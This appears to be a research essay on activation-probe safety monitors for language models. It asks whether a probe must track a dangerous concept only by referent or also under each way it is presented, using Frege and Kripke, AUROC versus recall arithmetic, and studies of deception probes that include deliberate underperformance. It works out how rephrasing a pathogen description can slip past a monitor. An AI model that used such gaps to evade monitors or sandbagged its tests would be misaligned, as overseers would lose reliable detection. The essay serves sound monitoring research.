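# Is it enough for a safety monitor to track what a dangerous concept refers to?

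## What a monitor reads, and what it means to track a concept

A safety monitor is a system that checks a language model in use and flags content or behaviour its developer has chosen in advance, such as a request for help with a bioweapon. Many monitors read the text going into and coming out of the model. Others read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and search them for signs of deception, of dangerous biological knowledge, or of awareness that a conversation is a test. Google already runs monitors of this second kind on public versions of Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind them.

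Reading activations takes little extra compute, because the model has to produce them anyway. The best monitors that Kramár and colleagues built did about as well as a second language model checking the same requests, with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Reading activations also provides a check that does not depend on what the model writes, which matters if a model might one day write harmless-looking text while pursuing a hidden goal.

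Developers build these monitors from examples. To catch talk of a certain pathogen, they collect passages that name or describe it in particular ways, but a user or the model itself may represent the same pathogen differently. It is therefore unclear whether a good monitor needs to track only the pathogen or also the various ways of representing it. This is partly an engineering question, but it is also close to a problem about meaning that the German logician Gottlob Frege raised in 1892 and that philosophers still debate.

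### From activations to an alarm

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that may have thousands of entries. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors to indicate whether a property is present.

To make one, a researcher gathers texts and labels each 1 if it has the property and 0 if it lacks it, then runs them through the model and records the activation vector x at one layer, often near the middle. The probe itself consists of a list of weights w, one for each entry of x, and a single number b, the bias. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the results gives w·x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then squeezes w·x + b into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that texts labelled 1 score high and texts labelled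 0 score low, with a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes. The language model itself does not change. In use, the probe raises a flag whenever

σ(w·x + b) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the developer picks.

Suppose, unrealistically, that the vectors had two entries and that training produced w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. A text with activations (2, 1) gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so its score is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. A text with activations (0, 1) gives −1.5 and a score of about 0.18. With τ at 0.6, the probe flags only the first text.

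Real texts have many tokens, so the probe must combine many vectors into one score. The simplest way is to average w·x over all tokens, but then one dangerous sentence in a long document barely changes the score. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long inputs with probes that focus on the highest-scoring tokens.

The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far a text lies along it. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that this direction has to do with the property the researcher had in mind. Training finds whatever difference best separates the two sets of examples, so the direction depends on how those sets differ. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) took care to control this difference. Following an earlier design, they gave a model the same factual sentence after two different instructions, one to pretend to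 be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive one, and trained the probe to tell which instruction had preceded the sentence. They also discarded the last five tokens of each sentence, so the probe had access to the opening words "The blue whale is the" but not to the word that makes the sentence true or false. Whatever the probe picked up therefore had to come from the instruction. The design alone can't show whether that was an intention to deceive or something more like the connotations of the word "deceptive".

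Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels. It is a second network that learns to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary, and then to rebuild the vector from those items. A feature is one such item, a direction in activation space that responds to a recognisable property. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the best-known case, from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, where the largest dictionary had 34 million items, with only about a hundred active at a time. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly.

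### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

For example, a probe might score four dangerous messages at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and five harmless ones at 0.75, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, it would flag three of the four dangerous messages, so its recall, the share of dangerous messages it flags, would be 75%. It would also flag one of the five harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 20%.

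Both figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the dangerous message scores higher in 18 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.9.

Researchers like AUROC because it lets them compare probes without agreeing on a threshold, but it can make a monitor look better than it is. If the highest harmless score rises from 0.75 to 0.95, the AUROC drops only to 0.8, yet a threshold strict enough to avoid all false alarms now catches nothing. Deployment requires a strict threshold because even a 1% false-positive rate produces ten thousand false alarms a day in a service that handles a million harmless messages daily.

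This happens outside toy examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor for AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of 38 real cases. Gao had required at least 40 cases and labels the test as having too little support, so the zero is not a firm estimate, but it shows how much AUROC and the share of cases caught at a fixed threshold can differ.

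Researchers usually choose a monitor's threshold on one set of examples so that 1% or 5% of the harmless ones exceed it, and then keep it fixed. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) does this, but it had only 51 harmless examples for calibration, so each false alarm changed the rate by almost two percentage points and the researchers could not hit a 1% target exactly. A fixed threshold can also become unsuitable when the model or the data changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that ordinary model updates shifted the false-positive rate but hardly changed AUROC. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. An experiment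 that reports only AUROC therefore does not show whether the monitor would have raised the alarm.

### The state and the thing it stands for

A direction in activation space can represent deception or the Golden Gate Bridge, but it is easily confused with what it represents. Philosophers of mind call the internal state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, compares them to the lines on a map and the territory. The word "feature" blurs the difference. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it sometimes for a component of the network and sometimes for a property of the input, so a "curve feature" may be a group of artificial neurons or an actual curve in a picture.

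A probe reads vehicles, but the people who deploy it care about content. The vehicle can change while the content, as far as anyone can tell, stays the same. In the work on distilled models just mentioned, further training rotated the direction for harmful requests by up to 35 degrees, yet a probe fitted to the original model still ranked requests about as well as before. The same content can also have more than one vehicle. Chalmers notes that a well-known technique for locating and editing facts inside a model treats "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately.

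In harder cases, it is unclear what the content is. Bridges other than the Golden Gate can activate the Golden Gate feature. That might be an error, like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, where someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The representation still means "cat", and the person has misapplied it. Or the feature might never have meant anything narrower than "famous bridge". The answer depends on what determines content, and there are several rival theories about that.

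Chalmers also distinguishes what a model is doing from what it is thinking about, which matters for detecting deception. The same dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has an item that is active when the model flatters its user. A model can flatter without having any concept of flattery, so the item may mark the model's behaviour and not something it is thinking about. Conversely, a model summarising a spy novel represents deception without deceiving anyone. "Tracking deception" could mean tracking either the behaviour or the thought, and a probe trained on one might be useless for the other.

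### One thing under several senses

Frege's example was the pair of expressions "the morning star" and "the evening star", which both refer to Venus, as Kennington (2026) explains in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Frege called the planet their reference. The expressions differ in sense, which is the way each one picks out the planet. Everyone already knows that the morning star is the morning star, but it took astronomy to establish that the morning star is the evening star. If reference were all there was to meaning, the two claims should be equally informative.

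Later philosophers call a thinker's way of representing a thing a mode of presentation. As a rough test, two modes differ if someone can reasonably accept a claim put one way and reject it put another, even though both versions attribute the same property to the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* applies this test to Lois Lane, who accepts that Superman is strong but denies that Clark Kent is. She isn't being irrational, because she doesn't know that they are the same person.

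The question of grain, as philosophers call it, is how much of this belongs to content. *Content Pluralism*, by Grzankowski and Buchanan, illustrates it with the country singer Garth Brooks, who once released a pop album in disguise as "Chris Gaines". A fan who doesn't know this might believe that Gaines is Canadian and that Brooks isn't. One tradition identifies the content of a belief solely by the objects and properties it refers to, which is called coarse referential content. On this view, the content of the first belief is the pair ⟨Brooks, being Canadian⟩, and the second belief contradicts it by denying the same pair. Frege's followers also include the mode of presentation in the content, which makes it fine-grained. The first belief is then about Brooks thought of as Gaines, so the two beliefs no longer contradict each other. Each side has a point, since the fan's beliefs concern one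 man but play different parts in what the fan will say and do.

The singer example also works with a pathogen. "The plague bacterium", "Yersinia pestis" and "the organism behind the Black Death" all refer to one species. But from the 1980s to the 2000s, some epidemiologists doubted that plague had caused the Black Death, because the recorded course and spread of the epidemic seemed to them wrong for plague. DNA evidence published in 2010 and 2011 showed that it had. Until then, a specialist could know Yersinia pestis thoroughly under its Latin name and reasonably deny that it had caused the Black Death. In coarse terms the specialist had one organism in mind all along, but in fine-grained terms there were two contents, and it took a discovery to learn that they concerned the same organism.

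The human record doesn't predict whether a monitor trained on laboratory writing that uses the Latin name will respond when a passage identifies the organism through fourteenth-century history. A model trained on literature that treats the connection as settled might link the two descriptions tightly, yet still represent differently two words that any bilingual cook treats as the same. Frege's test suggests where to look for a difference in mode of presentation in a model, but only measurements on the model can confirm one.

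### Wording, mode and kind

People tend to say that a probe "fails to generalise" when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The phrase covers at least three different events.

| Shift between training and use | What stays the same | Pathogen example | Deception example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of wording | The referent and the way the model represents it | The plague bacterium, by that name, in a chat message and then in an essay | The same lie in formal English and then in slang |
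| Change of mode | The referent | Yersinia pestis, then "the organism behind the Black Death" | The same false answer, represented first as a lie and then as a line the role requires |
| Change of kind | Only the broad category | The plague bacterium, then the anthrax bacterium | A white lie, then deliberate underperformance on a test |

Wording and mode are the hardest pair to tell apart because a new mode nearly always comes with new words. If recall falls when an experimenter replaces an organism's Latin name with a historical description, the cause may be the unfamiliar vocabulary or the unfamiliar way of picking out the organism. Separating the two requires a control that changes about as many words but keeps the mode the same, and few experiments include one.

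The kind of deception should be easier to separate, and Natarajan and colleagues do separate it from wording. They wrote training instructions for sixteen kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and another 34 pairs of instructions that only rephrase the contrast between honesty and dishonesty. In one of their ten test sets, a model deliberately underperforms on tests of its abilities.

By the standard definitions, which Williams and colleagues review, to lie is to state something one doesn't believe, and to deceive is to cause a false belief in someone on purpose. A white lie requires a statement the speaker doesn't believe. Deliberate underperformance requires no false statement about oneself, only a poor result that leads the examiners to the wrong conclusion. The two are different kinds of deception, unlike the evening star and the morning star, which astronomers could discover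 were the same object. A probe that catches white lies but misses deliberate underperformance fails because its training examples covered too little of the category, not because of Frege's problem.

This affects what an experiment can prove. Underperformance is part of what "deception" refers to, so a deception monitor that misses it is a bad one even if a monitor need only track the referent. People who think modes of presentation matter would also call it a bad monitor, so such misses can't decide between the two views, however many there are. The useful cases are those where the referent stays the same, the mode of presentation changes, and recall drops by more than new wording can explain.

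A monitor also doesn't need to catch every kind of deception. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms inside a model. The first hides from regulators the model's ability to write malware, the second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third makes the model decline to diagnose chest pain and send the user to emergency care. All three conceal something the model has information about, so a crude detector might flag them all as deceptive. But a sensible developer would want to remove only the first, so low recall on the other two would not matter.

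The same choice comes up for modes of presentation, and overall recall can hide it. Suppose that 90% of dangerous requests about plague use the common name, 8% the Latin name and 2% a historical description, and that a monitor catches 98%, 90% and 10% of them respectively. Its overall recall is about 96%, but it misses 90% of the requests that use the historical description. How serious that gap is depends on what someone can do with the organism when it is described to them that way, and on how easily someone trying to avoid the monitor could switch to that description. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these requests but also cause more false alarms on history homework.

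We can set the monitor's threshold at a level where false alarms are tolerable and measure recall separately for each presentation, meaning each way a user or the model might represent the dangerous thing. The question is then for which presentations recall must stay high for the monitor to work.

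## The case that tracking the referent is enough

One answer is that no presentation matters for its own sake. Developers who worry about plague should build a monitor that responds to plague, and they can leave the different ways of thinking about the organism to philosophers. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The harm comes from the thing and not from its description. Yersinia pestis is as deadly when a text calls it the organism behind the Black Death as when the text uses the Latin name.
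2. A monitor should therefore respond in the same way to the same thing, however a user or the model describes it.
3. A monitor is a detector. Its signal has to rise when the thing comes up and stay low otherwise, but it doesn't have to share the model's understanding of the thing, or understand anything.
4. So a monitor is good enough if its signal covaries reliably with the thing over the cases that occur in use.

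This argument is a reconstruction, and no author states it in full. The first two steps are common sense about safety. Philosophical theories of mental content support the third, and interpretability research provides evidence that a monitor could meet the condition in the fourth. The philosophers were mostly writing about animals and brains, and might not endorse the conclusion.

A smoke alarm illustrates the third step. It has no concept of fire, yet it goes off for both burning paper and burning oil. Being able to distinguish between them would not make it a better alarm.

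"Reliably" in the fourth step need not mean "almost without error". Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that an extremely weak correlation can be a good enough basis for avoiding predators, because being eaten is so harmful. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, similarly note that an animal does better to flee from many predators that aren't there than to miss a real one. A bioweapon monitor is in much the same position, as long as its operators can tolerate the number of false alarms.

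### Theories of content that leave out the mode of presentation

The philosophical support comes mainly from teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, which hold that what a state represents depends on its function, usually meaning what evolution or learning selected it for. Functions help explain error, which is a problem for the cruder theory that a state represents whatever causes it. On the cruder theory, someone who takes crumpled paper for a cat has made no mistake, because the belief is about cats or crumpled paper. If the state's function is to respond to cats, the belief is an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers generally offer these theories as accounts of referential content, the kind that settles whether a belief is true, and not of modes of presentation.

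Shea applies this kind of theory to the frog, the standard example in this literature. In a simplified version, a cell in the frog's eye makes the tongue dart to a particular location. Both a passing fly and a dark pellet on a wire set the cell off, and the frog cannot tell them apart. Shea still holds that the cell represents a fly at that location, or at least something "flyish", since the content is slightly indeterminate. The mechanism exists because catching flies kept frogs alive, and the flies' being small and black did not contribute to that nourishment. A detector can therefore be about flies even if it cannot distinguish them from pellets.

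On Shea's account, it also doesn't matter how anyone describes the location. If (x, y, z) is someone's favourite spot, then "fly at (x, y, z)" and "fly at my favourite location" have the same condition for success. Mann and Pain, in *Philosophical Psychology*, defend this sort of omission, arguing that teleosemantics doesn't have to explain how a representation can present one object in different ways.

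For Shea, coarse content still distinguishes between two properties even if exactly the same things have both. This matters for monitors because nearly every passage about plague in a training set may also be written in formal laboratory prose. A probe that tracks the prose style is tracking the wrong property, and a defender of the referent view can explain that error without appealing to Fregean sense.

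This support is limited, because Shea's theory covers states such as the firing of a retinal cell. Shea deliberately sets aside beliefs, desires and anything with the structure of natural-language sentences. A language model's representation of plague may well have more in common with these excluded states than with the firing of a cell in a frog's retina. So teleosemantics shows that a useful notion of representation can omit modes of presentation for some systems, but it doesn't show that modes of presentation make no difference in a language model.

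Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's states can refer to things outside text, such as bacteria, through correlation and function together, even though the model has never encountered those things directly. The correlation comes through the people who wrote the training text. Most people have likewise only heard about enriched uranium, and they can still talk about it. The function can come from training. If human judges rank a model's answers by factual accuracy and developers train the model on those rankings, training favours internal states that carry information about the facts, and carrying that information becomes their function. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand language, so their account supports the third step without assuming understanding.

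### Information, use and grain

Chalmers finds two principles behind many theories of content. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in which an organism evolved or a network was trained. According to the use principle, a state represents what its effects are directed at, so it represents plague if it drives processing and behaviour directed at plague. Researchers apply the first principle when they look for the inputs that activate a direction in a model's activations, and the second when they change the activation along that direction and watch what the model does.

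The consequences for grain are not Chalmers's own, but for the information principle they are fairly direct. On Shea's definition, a state F carries information about a condition G if

P(G | F) ≠ P(G),

that is, if observing F changes the probability of G. Let G be "this text is about Yersinia pestis", where "about" concerns only the organism. Now replace the Latin name with "the organism behind the Black Death". The organism is the same, so G is the same condition with the same probability, and no state can carry information about one without carrying it about the other. Differences in mode of presentation simply drop out.

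This philosophical support for the argument is weaker than it first appears, because a state can represent something and still fail to respond to many instances of it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passages are about plague, and that a direction in activation space responds only to the 20 that use the Latin name. When the direction is active, the probability that the passage is about plague rises from 1% to 100%, so by the information principle the direction is an excellent candidate for representing plague. As a monitor, however, it has a recall of 20%. Recall is the reverse probability, P(F | G), the chance that the direction is active given that the passage is about plague, and it can be low even when P(G | F) is perfect. Similarly, separate states for "Cheese" and "Fromage" could both be about cheese, yet a probe that read only one of them would miss much of a bilingual cookbook. Showing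 that a state has coarse content therefore does not show that it responds to the thing under every description, which the fourth step requires.

The use principle can make a state's content coarse or fine, depending on how we describe the state's effects. If we describe them by what they achieve in the world, such as feeding the frog, the content is coarse. But Chalmers also includes theories that identify content by the inferences a state supports, and these make finer distinctions. A fan who doesn't know that Chris Gaines is Garth Brooks will draw different conclusions from a thought about Gaines than from a thought about Brooks. The case for tracking the referent is therefore stronger if it rests on information rather than use.

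According to Chalmers, however, many philosophers believe that neither principle is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those but often leaves the content undetermined. Probes rely almost entirely on information, and critics object that correlations are easy to find, since a direction may correlate with a property that the model doesn't represent.

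The usual remedy is to intervene on the network's activations. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to read off which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activations to correspond to a white piece on a square that held a black one, the network chose moves that better suited a white piece there.

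A detector doesn't strictly need a direction that the model uses. An unused direction works as well as any other for as long as it correlates with talk of plague. But the model's use of a direction is some evidence that the correlation will last. If the model's answers about plague depend on a direction, that direction probably has to be active whenever the model answers competently, while an unused direction's correlation could disappear with the next batch of texts.

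### Features that respond to one subject in many forms

The case for tracking the referent would be much stronger if models themselves represented different presentations of the same thing in a shared way, because a probe could then read that shared representation. There is some evidence that they do. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Korean, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. This feature had the highest average activation in every language they show. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though they had trained the sparse autoencoder only on text.

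Features for countries come closer to a change of mode, since many respond to a description of the country as well as its name. Another feature responds to errors in computer code. It was active for division by zero and for a misspelled variable in three programming languages, but not for the same misspelling in ordinary English. Features for basic programming syntax were less general. They carried over to some extent from Python to Java, but not to more distant languages such as Haskell.

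These results are better evidence about false alarms than about recall. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations for each of four features, and where a feature was strongly active, the text fit its label. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responds to texts on its subject, and they offer the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check. All of those sentences name the bridge, in English or in translation. For the country features, they looked at the texts that produced the highest activations, a method that can't find relevant texts on which a feature is inactive.

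The size of the dictionary also matters. The smallest of their three dictionaries had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. A bioweapon classifier, for example, might cover only part of the subject if it were built from a single feature of a large dictionary.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, put numbers on transfer between languages. They took ready-made sparse autoencoders for Google's open model Gemma 2, recorded which features were clearly active over a whole message, and trained a simple classifier on that record to recognise toxic messages. They then compared a classifier trained on English with one trained on the language of the test. Their measure, F1, combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged messages that really are toxic, as 2PR/(P + R), so that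 1 is perfect. These are the results for the base model with nine billion parameters:

| Test language | F1 after training on English | F1 after training on the test language | Overlap between the two classifiers' top 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

A classifier trained without any toxic Russian messages does quite well on Russian, but much worse on Chinese. The overlap between two top-20 lists is the number of features on both divided by the number on at least one, so 0.061 means that the lists share about two features, and 0.237 means that they share seven or eight. Even where transfer is good, most of the important features differ, and no single "toxicity" feature accounts for the detection in every language. The transfer also doesn't depend on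 using sparse autoencoders. Across the languages, ordinary probes on the model's activations scored 0.792 at the middle layer, compared with 0.794 for the autoencoder features.

Translating the messages into English left the scores practically unchanged, at 0.593 for Chinese and 0.886 for Russian, so the unfamiliar language may not be the main reason the score fell from 0.856 to 0.592 on Chinese. (The paper describes the translation condition in two slightly different ways, so it may not be a clean test.) Perhaps the Chinese dataset contains other sorts of abuse, or its labellers used a different standard. In that case, the drop is at least partly due to a change in what counts as abuse, which isn't evidence against the referent view.

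The evidence from images is thinner, and Gallifant and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. For pictures of dolphins, a feature for ocean animals and their habitats was active in 77 of 100 cases. For pictures of clouds, a feature labeled "cloud computing and infrastructure" was active in 89 of 100. The labels are machine-written and may be wrong, but if this one is accurate, the feature tracks the word "cloud" rather than actual clouds.

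### Coarseness as a merit

Tracking only the referent could also reduce false alarms. A thing can be described in indefinitely many ways, and a monitor tied to one description will miss it under the others. If each description has its own monitor, the false alarms add up quickly. Ten monitors that each independently flag 1% of harmless messages together flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. To bring the total back to 1%, each would have to flag only about 0.1%, which requires a stricter threshold and so lowers recall. A single monitor that responded to the thing under all ten descriptions would avoid this problem, if someone could build it.

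The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, discussed a detector with only one route to its target. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-poor sediment where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby in the right position makes them swim up to their deaths. Because the bacteria have only one route to their target, nothing determines whether the magnets indicate a lack of oxygen or just magnetic north.

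Dretske suggested that a creature represents a distant thing, rather than the cues for it, if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because then no fixed list of cues could be what it represents. Philosophers dispute whether this works as a theory, but it seems sensible as advice for monitors. A probe that responds only to the words "Yersinia pestis" may detect only those words.

### Reliable over which cases

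The bacteria's magnets work in the open sea but fail next to a bar magnet. The main objection to the detector argument is that any correlation holds relative to some set of cases. The argument's fourth step refers to "the cases that occur in use" as if someone had already examined them.

Shea builds this relativity into the definition of a useful correlation. Suppose a particular shade of green on meat indicates a harmful bacterium. Someone who learns this from a bad meal may then avoid leaves of the same shade. If that shade in leaves also indicates a plant toxin, the person will be right, but only by accident. Shea therefore requires the correlation to hold throughout a region for a single reason. Many regions may qualify, some larger with a weaker correlation and some smaller with a stronger one. Shea doesn't single out any of them as the correct one, and which region matters depends on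 where the organism operates.

Shea explains why a detector exists and what it represents by looking at the region in which selection or learning took place. To predict whether a monitor will succeed, we have to look at the region in which it will operate, which can differ from the first. A probe could therefore represent plague because of its training and still miss most of the plague requests that arrive next year.

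A monitor's overall recall is the sum of the products pᵢrᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of dangerous requests that use presentation i and rᵢ is the monitor's recall on that presentation. The plague monitor had recall of 98% on the common name, 90% on the Latin name and 10% on a historical description, and it did well overall only because historical descriptions made up just 2% of dangerous requests. If the three shares were 50%, 20% and 30%, the same monitor would catch 70%. Users choose the shares, so those who knew of the gap could push recall down to 10% by using only historical descriptions. The highest recall guaranteed for every mix is the lowest rᵢ, and testers know rᵢ only for the presentations they have tried.

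A defender can reply that every detector has this problem, since nobody has tested a smoke alarm on all possible fires. That's fair, but we have a reason to trust smoke alarms on untested fires, because very different fires give off the particles that the alarm senses. The comparable reason to trust a probe would be that the model maps different presentations of an organism to one internal state, which the probe reads. The multilingual features are evidence that something like this sometimes happens. The small overlap between the toxicity classifiers suggests that transfer can also depend on features that are only partly shared, in which case success with one presentation is weak evidence about the next.

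The argument still holds as a specification. If a monitor responds to plague under every presentation that will occur, the developer doesn't need to know what else it captures about plague. But the developer has to check this on some set of presentations, and ordinary traffic reveals little about how the monitor handles rare ones, even if it was trained on large and varied data. A random sample of 100 dangerous requests in the first mix would contain about two historical descriptions, and missing both would lower measured recall by only two points. To find the gap, someone has to think of testing historical descriptions separately and collect enough of them.

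## The case that the mode of presentation matters

The opposing view starts from what monitors are for. A monitor should warn about what a model is going to do, and what a thinker does about a thing depends on how the thinker represents it. Put in terms of thinkers, Frege's argument has three steps:

1. A rational person can, like Lois Lane, accept a claim about a thing under one mode of presentation and reject it under another.
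2. No rational person, on reflection, both accepts and rejects exactly the same thought.
3. The two attitudes therefore differ in something other than the thing they are about, and this difference affects what the person concludes and does.

In *The Components of Content* (2002), Chalmers observes that someone who believes "I am in danger" takes evasive action, while someone who believes only that a certain person is in danger, without realising that they are that person, may do something else. Both beliefs concern the same individual, so content that consists only of outside objects does not capture the difference. Chalmers therefore gives thoughts a second component of content, which depends only on the thinker's internal state.

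### Pierre and the two cities

The case that fits monitors best comes from *A Puzzle About Belief* (Kripke, 1979). Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a distant city called "Londres" and sincerely says that it is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from neighbours who know no French. He learns the name "London" from them and says, in English, that London is not pretty. He doesn't realise that Londres and London are the same city, so he still says in French that Londres is pretty.

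In France, Pierre surely believed that London is pretty, as much as anyone else there who had heard the same stories, and he hasn't changed his mind since. But he also seems to believe that London is not pretty, because he says so on the same grounds as his neighbours. If an electric shock wiped out his French past, nobody would hesitate to credit him with that second belief, and a shock that destroys memories can't create a new belief. Yet if he has both beliefs, he contradicts himself, and he may be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. Kripke says Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen".

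A hypothetical device reads Pierre's brain and beeps when he thinks about London. Its builders trained it on recordings from his years in France, where it worked perfectly. After he moves to London, the device stays silent while he rents a room, learns the bus routes and complains about the streets. It beeps only when he daydreams in French about the pretty city across the Channel.

Kripke's second case involves only one name. Peter hears of Paderewski as a famous pianist and later hears of a Polish national leader called Paderewski. He thinks statesmen rarely have musical talent, so he assumes they are two men, when in fact they are the same man. A new mode of presentation usually brings new words, but Peter thinks of the man in two ways under the same name. Test examples that contain the right name may therefore cover only one of the ways a model represents the thing.

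Kripke did not offer the puzzle as support for Frege. It uses only two everyday principles: people believe what they sincerely and reflectively assent to, and translating a true sentence gives a true sentence. Fregeans had blamed similar absurdities on the assumption that two names for one thing are interchangeable in reports of belief. Kripke's derivation doesn't use that assumption, so the assumption may not be to blame. Those who hold that content is coarse also have a well-known reply, which *Content Pluralism* reviews. On this reply, someone like Pierre believes a content and its negation, and stays rational because he holds them under different internal guises, which belong to the vehicles of his beliefs and not to their content.

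That reply concedes what matters for monitoring, because a probe reads vehicles, the internal representations that carry content. If Pierre has two vehicles for London, a probe fitted to one can fail to detect his use of the other, whether or not the two share a content.

### What has to go wrong for a monitor to miss

The device fails because four things hold together:

1. Pierre has two internal states for one city.
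2. He can act on the state that he formed in England.
3. The builders fitted the device to the state that he formed in France.
4. The two states have too little in common for the English one to push the device's score over its threshold.

These are the conditions under which a change in the mode of presentation defeats a monitor, with a language model in place of Pierre and a pathogen in place of the city. If any one of them is not met, either the monitor does not miss the pathogen in this way or the miss does not matter.

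If the model has a single state for the organism, a probe that reads this state responds to every description the model links to the organism. Researchers can test for a single state. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) measures whether a model's activations for different mentions of one person, such as Barack Obama, form a compact cluster separate from the mentions of Joe Biden. This clustering is a matter of degree because the surrounding text also affects the activations, so researchers have to decide how far apart two groups of mentions must be to count as two states.

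A second state is harmless if the model can't act on it. Researchers can check this by intervening on the activations, as in the Othello experiment, and *When Meanings Meet* (2026) does so with translation. The researchers average the model's activations for one concept, "mill", as it translates the word between several pairs of languages. Then they ask the model to translate "skirt" into French from a language they haven't used yet, and replace the model's own activations with the average. If the model writes the French word for "mill", the languages share a representation of the concept and the output depends on it.

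The developers chose the training examples, so their records partly show whether they fitted the monitor to only one of the states. The records show which descriptions they used, but not what the probe learned from them. Overlap is the easiest condition to check, because developers can run the finished monitor on texts that use the second presentation and count how many scores exceed the threshold.

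### How much overlap is enough

A strict monitor can detect one state and miss nearly all cases of another, even when the two states overlap a good deal. Suppose that a probe's scores for harmless texts, measured in standard deviations, follow a normal distribution with an average of 0. A threshold of 2.33 then gives false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. Suppose also that harmful texts, under the presentation used in training, shift the activations by 4 standard deviations along the probe's direction. Their scores then average 4, and 95% of them exceed the threshold.

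A second presentation shifts the activations just as far, but along a different direction. The probe registers only the part of the shift that lies along its own direction. That part is 4c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions: 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations,

recall = Φ(4c − 2.33)

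AUROC = Φ(4c/√2).

The √2 appears because AUROC compares a random harmful score with a random harmless one, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2.

| Cosine c | Angle | Average harmful score | Recall at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 4 | 95% | 0.998 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 2.8 | 68% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 2 | 37% | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.4 | 3% | 0.61 |

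At this threshold, the monitor misses almost two-thirds of the harmful texts despite an AUROC of 0.92. The harmful texts score 2 on average, which is well above the harmless average but below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 would bring recall back to 95%, but the monitor would then flag 37% of harmless texts.

The model still contains the information. When c is 0.5, the second presentation also shifts the activations by about 3.5 standard deviations at right angles to the probe's direction, where the probe can't detect it. A probe fitted to the second presentation would catch 95% of these texts.

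An old probe still ranked requests well in the distilled models, but the same arithmetic suggests that its recall may have dropped. In this idealised setting, a rotation of 35 degrees, the largest found in those models, lowers AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.99 but cuts recall from 95% to 83%.

The calculation assumes that the noise is equally large in every direction, that harmful and harmless texts have the same noise, and that both presentations shift the activations equally far. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Training tilts a probe away from the noisy directions, so the cosine between two raw shifts doesn't determine recall. A presentation that was rare in the model's training data might also produce a smaller shift, which would lower recall further. A cosine of 0.1 is still larger than chance would typically produce, since two random directions in a space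 of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. Measured cosines, such as those between the directions for different forms of deception, are therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor works unless its recall is also measured.

### Does a model that knows the identity merge the two states?

Pierre's confusion ends once someone tells him that Londres is London. A defender of the referent view can reply that language models get equivalent information from their training text, which includes encyclopedias that list an organism's names side by side. A model that has learned that two names refer to the same organism may merge its internal states for them, and a probe fitted to one name would then work for the other.

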